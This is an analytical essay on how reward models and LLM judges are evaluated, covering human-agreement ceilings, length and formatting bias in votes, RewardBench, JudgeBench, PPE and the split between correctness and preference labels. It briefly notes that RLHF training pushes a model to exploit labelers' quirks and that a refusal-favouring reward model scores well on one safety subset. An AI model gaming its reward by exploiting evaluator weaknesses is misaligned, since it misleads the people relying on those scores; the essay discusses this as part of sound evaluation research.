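In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the main evaluations. With a = 0.73, p is about 0.84, so a randomly chosen person picks the more popular response about 84% of the time. A perfect judge always picks that response, so it can expect to match about 84% of the labels. The 72.6% agreement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives almost the same ceiling.

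The calculation assumes that people disagree equally on every pair. If disagreement varies between pairs, the ceiling is lower. Let d be the popular response's share of choices minus the other response's share. Agreement on that pair is (1 + d²)/2, and the perfect judge's accuracy is (1 + d)/2. The overall agreement rate fixes the average of d², so the average of d, and with it the judge's overall accuracy, is highest when d is the same on every pair.

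In the extreme case, people agree completely on 46% of pairs and are split evenly on the other 54%. Two people then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 73%. The perfect judge also scores 73%, because it can do no better than a coin flip on the evenly split pairs. With an agreement rate of 73%, the ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%.

The summarization study gives some evidence of where the ceiling lies in that range. Agreement between its researchers ran from about 65% on the hardest type of comparison to about 80% on the easiest. If half the pairs were of the hardest type and half of the easiest, and pairs of the same type drew equal disagreement, the ceiling would be 83.1%. If the same total disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, the ceiling would be 83.5%, so this much unevenness barely changes it.

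Disagreement could still vary a lot within each type, but another result suggests that it doesn't vary wildly. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If disagreement were equal on every pair, and labelers and researchers were equally reliable, agreement should rise to about 78%. If everyone agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it would stay at 72%, because the majority of three random choices is also random. So the ceiling for those summaries is probably nearer the top of the range, although the agreement rates have margins of error of a few points.

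Majority votes can also raise the ceiling. With p = 0.84 on every pair, the majority of three people picks the popular response 93% of the time, so a perfect judge could match 93% of those labels. This requires three votes per pair instead of one.

Ceilings differ between datasets because some pairs are easier than others. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the formula requires, as the chance that two randomly chosen people agree on a random question. Their 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so one answer was often plainly better. GPT-4 matched those raters 85% of the time once the researchers left out ties and reversals. The ceiling on those pairs must therefore be about 85% or higher, above the 84% for summaries.

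With more than two options, people agree less, and the two-option formula no longer applies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses, against 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, three annotators chose one of four labels for each sample and were unanimous on 39%. On average, two annotators gave the same label about 57% of the time.

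No one can calculate the ceiling for PPE's preference pairs, because each pair has only one vote. Arena visitors are untrained, which would lower agreement, but dropping ties probably raises it. If the ceiling is also between 73% and 84%, the best judges of 2024 were 4 to 15 points below it. In that case, a score of 68% on preference pairs is much better than it looks, and a gap of a few points between two judges can be a large part of the possible improvement left.

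People with the same tastes can still disagree because one of them missed something. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons with each other. Some may have given way to a more confident colleague, but a rise that large suggests that they had often missed something a colleague could point out. This supports part of Tan and colleagues' argument, since it means that many quick votes are mistakes by the voter's own standards.

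### Do votes reward length and formatting?

The most common complaint about preference labels is that people vote for long, well-formatted responses. The length rule's 59.8% means Arena voters chose the longer response about six times in ten. Mikhailov and colleagues found almost the same share, 60.2%, among annotators who averaged 12 minutes per example.

LLM judges favour longer responses even more than people do. In the PRIMEAPE comparisons, they chose the longer response 64.9% of the time. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer response about equally when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but when one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Similarly, in PPE, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of votes overall but only 52.7% when the voter chose the shorter response.

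Supporters of preference labels can answer that a longer response is often more complete, in which case the voters are right to choose it. They can also correct for style statistically. Chatbot Arena applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models, giving each one a score s, and style control adds the style differences between the two responses:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + β₁ × length difference + β₂ × formatting difference))]

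The fit uses all the votes to estimate β₁ and β₂, which measure how much length and formatting help a response win. This lowers s for a model that wins mainly by writing more. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's extra length alone would have won 55%. In the units inside the exponential, A's total advantage is 0.41, and length accounts for 0.20 of it. The remainder, about 0.20, corresponds to the 55% win rate A would have against B if their responses were equally long.

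Frick and colleagues applied this correction for length and markdown formatting to the votes on the nine language models they had trained. Every model's score fell by between two and seven points, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrank from 44 points to 39. The order of the top six stayed the same. Length and formatting therefore explain only about a tenth of that gap, though all nine models started from the same base model and may have written in similar styles.

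Style control is a weaker defence of pairwise accuracy, because it corrects the scores of whole models but leaves the label on each pair unchanged. PPE's preference accuracy uses the original votes, so a reward model can still score higher by favouring longer responses.

The correction can also remove too much. If better models write longer answers because they cover more of what the user asked, style control attributes part of that improvement to length. Mikhailov and colleagues make a similar point about their own figures, since length and content vary together. The correction covers only the features someone has chosen to measure, so a confident tone that hides an error, as in Wen and colleagues' study, would still win votes.

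### Whose preferences?

Voting also treats people as if they all wanted much the same thing. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, object that users who give a model the same task can want different responses. One person may want a technical explanation and another a simple one. A benchmark that labels one as better for everybody can't test whether a reward model can adapt to different users.

To test this, they collected prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each in different styles. Each style was defined by its level, out of five, of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two styles had to differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, so that only that response would suit it. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery",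 the prompt matching a terse, formal response asks for a precise legal definition, while the prompt matching a casual, wordy one is about a community safety workshop for teenagers.

The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses and 13,164 prompts, including two rewordings of every prompt. The best of 24 reward models and judges picked the matching response in 70.0% of pairs. The best score for ranking the matching response first among all four was 49.3%, compared with 25% by chance.

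Rewording the prompt also changed many of the results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored highest on pairs, ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58.0% of cases. Qwen3-235B, which scored highest at picking the best of four, kept the same order in only 16.3% of cases when it had to write the whole ranking at once.

These results show that reward models often miss a preference even when the prompt makes it clear. They are weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the labels come from how Zhou and Li built the data, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. In effect, RMGAP tests whether a reward model can follow instructions about style, which supporters of preference labels would also want it to do.

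The harder case is a prompt that leaves the style open. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for a summary want bullet points and 40% want prose. Neither group is mistaken, but the label ceiling on such pairs is 60%, and a reward model that matches the votes will always score bullet points higher. A language model trained to maximise that reward will tend to use bullet points for everyone, including the 40% who want prose. More votes would not help, because the reward model needs information about the person asking. Without it, "human preference" means the preference of the majority of voters.

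In PPE, those voters are people who chose to visit a website for comparing chatbots. The leading judges matched votes about as well in other languages as in English. GPT-4o, for instance, matched 67.8% of votes on English prompts and 67.6% on the rest. The similar scores offer some reassurance about language, but they don't show whether people who never visit the site would vote the same way.

### What happens to ties

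A label that names one winner doesn't show how close the choice was. Because PPE leaves ties out of its accuracy score, a judge gets no credit for recognising that two responses are equally good. Voters who see little difference but pick a response anyway add nearly random labels, which lower the highest accuracy a judge can reach.

Mikhailov and colleagues kept ties in the human labels, and their twelve judges handled them badly. Across the five criteria, a baseline that always gave the most common label, often a tie, scored 66.0%. Only Gemini-2.5-Pro scored higher, at 68.8%. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed, the judges had picked a winner and the annotator had marked a tie.

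The tie labels have problems too. Annotators declared a tie on naturalness in 95.1% of French pairs but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs. The French responses were probably not that much more alike. Fifteen annotators covered seven languages, and only one labelled each pair, so a few people's habits could produce most of that difference. Allowing ties therefore removes some random choices, but annotators can then disagree about how large a difference has to be before it counts.

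A single overall vote can also hide a trade-off, as when one response is more truthful and the other more natural. PRIMEAPE's annotators preferred different responses on different criteria in only 10.2% of pairs. But its prompts mostly don't require expertise, and conflicts between truthfulness and style may be more common where errors are harder to spot.

### Checking votes against more votes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives an early warning about using human preference as the final standard. When the same people supply the training labels and evaluate the result, a high score shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, but not that their judgements capture what matters. Training also encourages the model to exploit any quirks in how they choose.

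PPE is open to a version of this criticism because its preference pairs and the votes in its training experiment both come from Chatbot Arena visitors. If those visitors tend to approve fluent but wrong answers, a reward model with the same weakness will do well on the preference pairs, and a language model trained with it will do well in the later votes. The two results would support each other even though both rested on the same mistake. Only the correctness pairs have labels that don't depend on the visitors, and Frick and colleagues judge even those pairs by how well scores on them predict the visitors' votes.

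A supporter could reply that the standard is what people prefer after they have had time to check the responses and discuss them. Labels based on those preferences would probably match the answer key much more often on questions that have one, and would still cover requests that don't. But they would be slow and expensive to collect.

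## The view that the two are separate skills and need separate scores

On the third view, correctness pairs and preference pairs are each valid for their own purpose, and neither is a flawed version of the other. A developer who wants a reward model to choose between two programs needs correctness pairs, which measure how often it picks the one that works. Preference pairs measure how often the model picks the response people like, which matters to a developer training a chatbot to suggest holiday destinations. Developers should see both scores, because an average wouldn't show how well the model does either job.

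The tests measure different things almost by definition, but whether a judge can be good at one and poor at the other depends on the judges. If every judge that did well on correctness pairs did equally well on preference pairs, one score would be enough in practice.

### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 mix their labels

RewardBench, which Malik and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark for reward models, has five sections with quite different labels.

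| Section | Pairs | What makes a response the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A stronger model wrote it (290), or it has a much higher rating on the MT-Bench questions (68) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the instruction better (419), or has a slightly higher MT-Bench rating (37) |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request (490), or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words (250) |
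| Reasoning | 1,431 | Its code works and the other's has a bug (984), or its maths is right and the other's is wrong (447) |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | It won in one of four older preference datasets |

Only Reasoning consists entirely of correctness pairs. In its maths pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a judge could pick the correct solution just by recognising human writing. JudgeBench avoids this weakness.

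In the 2024 results, the total is the plain average of the five section scores, so each of the 358 Chat pairs has four times the weight of each of the 1,431 Reasoning pairs. Models with similar totals can also have very different section scores. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct averaged 75.8% and Starling-RM-7B-alpha 74.7%, but Mixtral scored 92.1% on Reasoning and 50.3% on Prior Sets, no better than guessing, while Starling scored 74.6% on Reasoning and 68.6% on Prior Sets. Part of this difference comes from the type of model. Mixtral's scores are implicit rewards from DPO, and Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generally did poorly on the older preference data in Prior Sets.

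Malik and colleagues used no human votes in RewardBench 2 because a preference label makes somebody's subjective choice a training target. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts fall into six subsets. In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones.

| Subset | Prompts | What makes a response the winner | How the researchers set or checked the label |
|---|---|---|---|
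| Focus | 495 | It answers the user's prompt, while the losers answer altered versions of it | By construction; they checked the method, not every item |
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two LLMs had to agree |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the model should not fulfil | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every item |
| Maths | 183 | Its answer is right | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
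| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | By hand |

Malik and colleagues call the whole benchmark accuracy-based, but accuracy means different things in different parts of it. In Factuality, a response with an error counts as correct if both LLMs miss the error. In Safety, the response that doesn't comply always wins, so a reward model that simply favoured refusals would do well. The total is again an unweighted average of the subset scores, which gives one Ties prompt nearly five times the weight of one Focus prompt.

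### Equal averages, opposite profiles

Suppose a benchmark has both kinds of pair, and two invented judges get these scores.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Preference pairs | 61% | 74% |
| Average, half of each | 73% | 73% |
| Average, 80% correctness pairs | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| Average, 20% correctness pairs | 65.8% | 73.6% |

With equal weights the two judges get the same score, but they make different errors. Over 1,000 pairs of maths solutions like those in the test, Judge A would pick the wrong one 150 times and Judge B 280 times. Over 1,000 pairs of holiday suggestions, Judge A would disagree with the voter 390 times and Judge B 260 times. The last two rows show that whoever builds the benchmark decides which judge wins by choosing the mix of pairs. Judge A comes out ahead whenever correctness pairs make up more than half of the total.

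The label ceiling also distorts the average of the two scores. A perfect judge can score 100% on correctness pairs, but if the ceiling on preference pairs is 80%, useful scores there run only from 50% to 80%. Judge A's 85% on correctness covers 35 of the 50 available points, and Judge B's 74% on preference covers 24 of 30. If each score is converted to a share of its available range before averaging, Judge A gets 53% and Judge B gets 62%, so they no longer tie. This correction requires a known ceiling, which can't be determined from PPE's single votes.

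Even with separate scores, a developer has to pick one reward model, and RLHF needs a single number for each response. The developer still has to weigh correctness against preference, but separate scores let them choose weights that suit the product.

Two of Malik and colleagues' own reward models had similar averages on RewardBench 2 but very different scores on some of its subsets. Both were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one trained on the Tulu mix (about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o) and the other on the Skywork mix (about 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets). The Tulu version averaged 69.4% and the Skywork version 70.5%. On Factuality, the Tulu version led by 75.4% to 62.5%, while on Focus the Skywork version led by 92.3% to 76.2%. All five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A developer worried about made-up facts would choose the wrong version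 by relying on the average.

Training Llama on both sets gave 74.3% on Factuality and 90.7% on Focus, close to the better score on each. So the weaknesses came mainly from gaps in the training data, and the model did not have to give up one ability to gain the other.

The example also suggests that two scores may not be enough. Malik and colleagues built both Factuality and Focus to have objectively right and wrong answers, so this split is within what they count as accuracy. A single correctness score would hide both this split and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's maths and code scores on PPE.

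### Judges that match on RewardBench and separate on JudgeBench

The 17 judges that Li and colleagues ran on JudgeBench also judged 1,500 RewardBench pairs. The table shows eight of them.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |
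| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |

The first seven judges are within 2.2 points of each other on RewardBench but spread across 22 points on JudgeBench. The Skywork reward model had the second-highest RewardBench score of the 17 judges but tied for thirteenth on JudgeBench. Someone choosing a judge for difficult maths or code could learn very little from the RewardBench scores.

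RewardBench tests both preference and correctness, so this is not simply a contrast between the two. The 1,500 pairs include 446 from its Reasoning section. JEV and GPT-6 both scored 99–100% on the code pairs in that section, but JEV trailed GPT-6 by 21.4 points on JudgeBench's code pairs. A program's behaviour determines the label in both sets. According to Li and colleagues, the results differ because the bugs in RewardBench are visible in the text, while a judge has to trace what JudgeBench's programs do.

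Difficulty explains part of the gap between JEV and GPT-6. Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by counting how many of the other 13 LLM judges got it wrong. On items that none of them got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 were both right more than 99% of the time. On items that three to five got wrong, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13.1 points across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval combined, but by 28.9 points on JudgeBench alone. On items that six to nine got wrong, the gaps were 15.3 and 42.2 points. Since JEV falls further behind on JudgeBench even among items of similar difficulty, the kind of task seems to matter too.

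Li and colleagues divide verdicts into those a judge can read off the text and those it has to work out. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on refusals, and on checking an answer against a supplied document. It trailed by 7.0 points on expert knowledge, 12.9 on code, 14.3 on maths and 27.6 on logic puzzles. Checking an answer against a document tests correctness, yet JEV trailed by only 1.1 points there. These results support separate scores for the two kinds of verdict, rather than for preference and correctness.

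A pooled score can also hide a loss on one benchmark. Li and colleagues simulated a way to save money in which a cheap judge decides the pairs it is confident about and GPT-6 decides the rest. When the Skywork model was the cheap judge, it counted as confident if its scores for the two responses differed by at least four. Compared with GPT-6 alone, this arrangement gained 2.8 points on 1,340 RewardBench pairs and lost 6.7 on 270 JudgeBench pairs, a pooled gain of about 1.2 points. A developer who saw only the pooled figure and used the arrangement to mark hard maths would probably get worse results than with GPT-6 alone.

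### Training a judge for breadth or for depth

The judges in that comparison differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't show why a judge does well on a particular kind of pair. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one model that differed mainly in how they reason before giving a verdict. Breadth reasoning compares two responses on many criteria. Depth reasoning solves the user's problem first and then checks the responses against the solution. The researchers produced examples of both in four steps.

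1. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two responses in a training pair and wrote out its reasoning.
2. It split that reasoning into units, usually three to five. Each unit had a criterion (such as clarity), a judgement of both responses on it, and a verdict.
3. For a breadth example, it merged the units from two separate comparisons and removed repeats and rare criteria.
4. For a depth example, it worked through the user's problem, chose at most three criteria, and judged the responses on them again with its solution in view.

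One of the paper's examples is a question in Japanese about relations between Afghanistan and Pakistan, with one detailed response in English and another in Japanese. The breadth judge picked the Japanese one because language was among its criteria, while the depth judge concentrated on the historical content and picked the English one. Another example is a chemistry question, and this time the depth judge was right. It worked out the correct option and picked the response that gave it, while the breadth judge preferred a longer response that went through every option but chose the wrong one.

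The training data contained 30,876 pairs. Nearly half (14,876) came from HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons covering chat, science, code and several languages. Four other datasets supplied 4,000 each on code, maths, safety and instruction following. The base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, first learned to imitate the written reasoning on about 9,000 pairs. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 21,000 more, with a reward that depended only on whether its verdict matched the label.

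Zhang and colleagues trained four versions. One learned from ordinary, unstructured reasoning, one from breadth only and one from depth only. The fourth, Mix-GRM, learned breadth for preference pairs and depth for correctness pairs. The table gives each version's average accuracy on pairs from five benchmarks, which the researchers sorted into preference and correctness.

| Reasoning | Preference, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after imitation | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
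|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Mix-GRM | 70.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 78.7% |

After imitation, breadth scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary reasoning on preference and 2.0 lower on correctness, while depth scored 2.3 lower on preference and 0.6 higher on correctness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each style suits one kind of task and hurts performance on the other.

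Reinforcement learning removed that trade-off for depth but not for breadth. Depth caught up with breadth on preference, at 71.0%, and led it by 6.2 points on correctness, where breadth stayed 4.9 points below ordinary reasoning. A developer who had to choose one style would choose depth. Mix-GRM did best on both kinds of pair, so one model can have both abilities.

Other evidence in the paper still favours the idea that the two tasks call for different reasoning. After imitation, Mix-GRM used the reasoning style intended for each type of pair 73% of the time. This rose to 95% after reinforcement learning, although the reward never depended on style. Length doesn't explain the differences, because breadth-style verdicts did worse on correctness despite being longer (824 tokens on average, against 702 for depth).

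Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. Depth's 0.6-point gain on correctness may come from an error in the published table, which gives depth 63.7% on the correctness part of RewardBench 2. The two subset scores are 45.1% and 75.4%, which average 60.3%, and at that score the gain disappears. If all eleven correctness subsets count equally, depth leads ordinary reasoning by 1.5 points. It scored much higher on two maths sets and MMLU-Pro but lower on six of the other eight.

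The preference group also has problems. It includes the chat pairs from RM-Bench, and Li and colleagues point out that the responses in style-matched pairs there differ by subtle errors in content. After reinforcement learning, depth scored 75.6% on the chat pairs and breadth scored 70.1%. Without those pairs, breadth would lead on preference by about 1.3 points, so depth appears equal only because of pairs that arguably test correctness. Breadth's largest lead over depth in the preference group is on RMB, which Malik and colleagues say was labeled by an LLM judge.

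PPE's Chatbot Arena votes are the group's clearest test of agreement with people, and the reasoning styles hardly differ on them. After imitation training, breadth scored 63.5% and ordinary reasoning 64.3%. After reinforcement learning, all four versions scored between 65.8% and 66.0%. The experiment gives good evidence that breadth without depth lowers accuracy on correctness pairs, but almost none that breadth helps a judge predict what people choose.

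### Is following an instruction a matter of correctness?

Any scheme with two scores has to classify every pair as a test of either correctness or preference, and instruction following is hard to classify. IFEval, one of PPE's sources, contains prompts with requirements that a program can check. Frick and colleagues count it as correctness, while Zhang and colleagues count it as preference, along with the precise instruction-following subset of RewardBench 2.

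One prompt in that subset asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Two of the losing responses explain the word properly but put an emoji only at the very end. The argument for calling this correctness is that a program assigns the label, so no voter's taste affects it. But the two explanations contain no false statements. They fail because this user wanted emojis, and what a user wants is normally a matter of preference. Tan and colleagues avoid the choice by ranking instruction following separately, ahead of both correctness and style.

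If the source of the label determines how a pair is classified, these are correctness pairs. Reclassifying them would change Zhang and colleagues' figures, because IFEval makes up half of their preference score for PPE and the emoji-type prompts make up half of their preference score for RewardBench 2. With both moved to correctness and the apparent table error corrected, depth's 0.6-point gain after imitation becomes a loss of about half a point. The larger result holds, with depth still 5.4 points ahead of breadth on correctness after reinforcement learning.

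It is unclear from the scores which of the two skills instruction following belongs to, and it may well be a third skill that needs its own score. On IFEval, all four versions scored between 54% and 57.5% at both stages of training, so neither breadth nor depth made much difference. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leading models that Malik and colleagues tested, scored 98.4% on Focus, where the losing responses answer a different prompt, but 66.3% on precise instructions.

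### How closely the two scores move together

The best evidence against separate scores comes from Malik and colleagues, who ran 17 of their reward models on PPE and found a correlation of 0.93 between scores on the human votes and scores on the correctness pairs. The square of that correlation is 0.86, so a linear fit on one set of scores would account for about 86% of the variation in the other. If that held for all judges, the second score would add little.

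The choice of models probably raised this figure. Malik and colleagues selected reward models of widely varying quality, and a bad reward model tends to do badly on everything. Developers usually choose among good ones, whose scores are closer together and whose individual strengths matter more. All 17 models also used the same tokenizer, so they are less varied than commercially available judges. There can also be exceptions even when the correlation is high, such as PPE's length rule, which did much better on votes than on correctness.

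### How recent papers report PPE

PPE has separate preference and correctness scores, but papers differ in whether they keep them apart. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each its own column, then averages both with four other benchmark scores. InternLM2-7B-Reward, Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B are almost equal on that average, at 61.6%, 61.8% and 61.9%, even though their RewardBench 2 scores range from 45.5% to 58.1%. Each model's preference and correctness scores on PPE are at most 2.5 points apart, so here the average hides differences between benchmarks more than differences between preference and correctness.

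Malik and colleagues also report the two parts separately. Li and colleagues use only the correctness pairs. Zhang and colleagues give a single PPE score in their main results and regroup the pairs later in the paper.

That single figure can hide a loss in one skill behind a gain in the other, which a developer would want to know about. After imitation, Mix-GRM scored 62.1% on PPE overall, and the version with ordinary reasoning scored 61.1%. Mix-GRM was ahead on PPE's maths pairs, by 82.1% to 71.8%, but behind on the human votes, by 62.0% to 64.3%. With roughly 10,000 votes in the test, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

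## When the two kinds of label disagree

A correctness label and a preference label can contradict each other only if exactly one of the two responses is correct. Many preference pairs don't meet this condition, but they still count towards a judge's preference score. Two judges can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two tests even when voters rarely choose a wrong answer.

### Which pairs each test uses

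When a question has a right answer, a pair can contain one correct response, two or none. Other requests, such as the birthday toast, have no right answer.

| Pair | Correctness test | Preference test |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | Included; the correct response wins | Included; either response can win |
| Both correct | Not included | Included; clarity, style or fit with the request decides |
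| Both wrong | Not included | Included; usefulness or style decides |
| No right answer exists | Not included | Included; the voter's taste decides |

Frick and colleagues point out that no reward model can pick a better response when all the responses are right or all are wrong. That is true if responses are judged only by the answer key, but people can still prefer one of two correct responses. Under the rating guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters call a response "better" if both are correct and it is significantly clearer or better formatted. They call it "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. But major differences in readability and formatting also justify "much better", so the guidelines alone don't determine how to rate a pair in which the more readable response contains the major mistake.

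People can also prefer one of two wrong responses. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), programmers rated 213 pieces of generated code that failed their unit tests, and scored 90 of them (42%) as at least "somewhat useful". If two of these failing programs were drawn at random, there would be about a 49% chance that only one met this standard. The chance may be lower for two failing answers to the same problem. Only 2 of the 77 programs that passed their tests scored below "somewhat useful", so passing was a much more reliable sign that a program was useful than failing was that it wasn't.

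### How two judges can swap places

In this invented example, 30% of the pairs in a preference test have exactly one correct response, and people choose it 80% of the time. Judge C (for correctness) always picks the correct response in those pairs and guesses on the rest. Judge T (for taste) guesses on those pairs but matches people's choices on 70% of the rest.

On a correctness test, C scores 100% and T scores 50%. On the preference test,

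C = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%

T = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 64%

The ranking reverses mainly because C has to guess on pairs where correctness doesn't distinguish the two responses. These guesses account for 35 of the 41 points C loses on the preference test, and the other six come from pairs where people chose the wrong response. If people always chose the correct response, C would score 65% and T would still score 64%.

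The same calculation works for any judge. Let s be the share of pairs with exactly one correct response, q the probability that people choose it, c the judge's accuracy at finding it, and m the share of the other pairs on which the judge matches people. Then

preference accuracy = s × [c × q + (1 − c) × (1 − q)] + (1 − s) × m

The judge matches a vote on a one-correct pair when both are right or both are wrong, and these two cases are the two terms in the bracket. With s = 0.3 and q = 0.8, raising c by ten points raises the preference score by only 1.8 points, while raising m by ten points raises it by 7. A developer who improved a judge's maths and then tested it on votes like these might not notice the improvement.

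The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes on one-correct pairs are independent of the voters' mistakes. This doesn't affect C's score, because C makes no mistakes on those pairs, but it does affect T's. If T is wrong on every pair where the voter is wrong, it matches 70% of the votes on one-correct pairs instead of 50%, and its preference score rises to 70%. If T is right on every pair where the voter is wrong, its score falls to 58%, just below C's. A judge trained on human votes probably shares some of the voters' mistakes, so the true gap between T's and C's preference scores is likely to be wider than the one the formula gives.

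The result also depends on the share of one-correct pairs. The next table changes that share and keeps everything else the same.

| Pairs with exactly one correct response | Judge C | Judge T |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 59% | 64% |
| 40% | 62% | 62% |
| 60% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 77% | 52% |

The two tests agree on the better judge once the share of pairs with exactly one correct response passes 40%. Whether a real set of pairs reaches that level depends on how hard the questions are for the models that answer them. If one model writes both responses and gets the question right with probability a each time, the chance of exactly one correct response is 2a(1 − a). This is at most 50%, and it is above 40% only when a is between about 28% and 72%. When the questions are much easier or harder than that, the responses are usually both right or both wrong. Two models of very different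 strength can produce a higher share, such as 74% if one is right 90% of the time and the other 20%.

C and T are extreme cases, because each has only one of the two skills. A judge with C's accuracy on one-correct pairs and T's on the rest would score 73% on preference, higher than either. If judges that are better at one skill are usually better at the other, the tests will mostly rank them in the same order. This would fit the correlation of 0.93 that Malik and colleagues found across their 17 reward models.

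### What makes the labels diverge

The two kinds of label disagree more on hard questions because voters can't see the error. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, says its fact-checking system can verify claims such as the default value of a setting in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Such a claim can be checked in the documentation, but a voter who doesn't know the library can't tell from the response whether it is true.

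Raters may also lack the relevant expertise, even if they know the general subject well. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), three software developers compared each of 207 pairs of programs, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. In 73.9% of pairs, the majority judged the programs equally secure. The published scores imply that when the developers did pick one as safer, they were right about 87% of the time. So they usually missed the difference, but seldom took the flawed program for the safer one. If they had been asked which program they liked better, they would have had to choose on grounds other than security for most of these pairs.

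Lack of time can have the same effect on questions that need no expertise. Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data, describes an Arena vote for a response that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Simple arithmetic shows that the areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it analysed. The figure warrants caution because Surge has a commercial interest in the subject, and because two people choosing at random between two responses would disagree only 50% of the time.

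Large style differences give voters a reason to choose the wrong response even when the fault is easy to find. In one pair from *WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated web applications, the human rater preferred an application that has a polished interface but crashes when used for its main purpose. The other application is less polished, but its core functions work.

Pairs with two acceptable answers also widen the gap, because they lower the share of pairs in which only one answer is correct. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers with a for loop. One program uses a loop and the other calls itself repeatedly. Both pass the same tests, but only the first is what the user asked for. Such differences are probably common. When the researchers added five checkable instructions, such as limits on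 line length or documentation requirements, to each of 1,140 programming tasks, the best of 31 models followed all five on only 46.75% of tasks.

They also compared models' scores with their ratings from Arena's coding votes. A combination of test results and instruction following correlated with the ratings better than either did alone. This fits the idea that voters use both criteria, though the evidence is about whole models, not individual votes.

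Researchers can remove some of these conditions by changing how they collect labels. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters with at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM field saw the reference answer beside the two responses. They had to put correctness first and could use length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They could also call a pair a tie or mark both responses as bad. Raters who can see the answer need much less time and expertise to find the correct response. But for pairs with exactly one correct response, the resulting label is close to a correctness label applied by hand, and it provides little evidence of what users would choose for themselves.

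### Pairs that carry both labels

Measuring the conflict rate directly requires pairs that have both an objective label and a human choice. A few datasets have both, and their conflict rates range from about 6% to 68%, largely because people were asked different questions.

The clearest case of disagreement is in the correctness section of CodePrefBench, a benchmark by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues. Each of its 660 pairs of programs has a human-written solution and a model's solution that failed its tests. Three developers judged every pair for correctness, taking 6.8 minutes each on average. Their majority verdict scored 84.9%, with half credit for ties. The range published with that score implies that the majority chose the correct program on 75.5% of pairs, called 18.8% a tie, and chose the wrong program on 5.7%.

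Excluding ties, the developers were right 93% of the time. If voters in the invented example were that accurate, Judge C's preference score would rise from 59% to 63%, still a point below Judge T's. Ordinary votes are probably less accurate, because the developers knew they were judging correctness and each verdict combined three opinions. The developers may also have recognised the human-written code, which was always the correct one.

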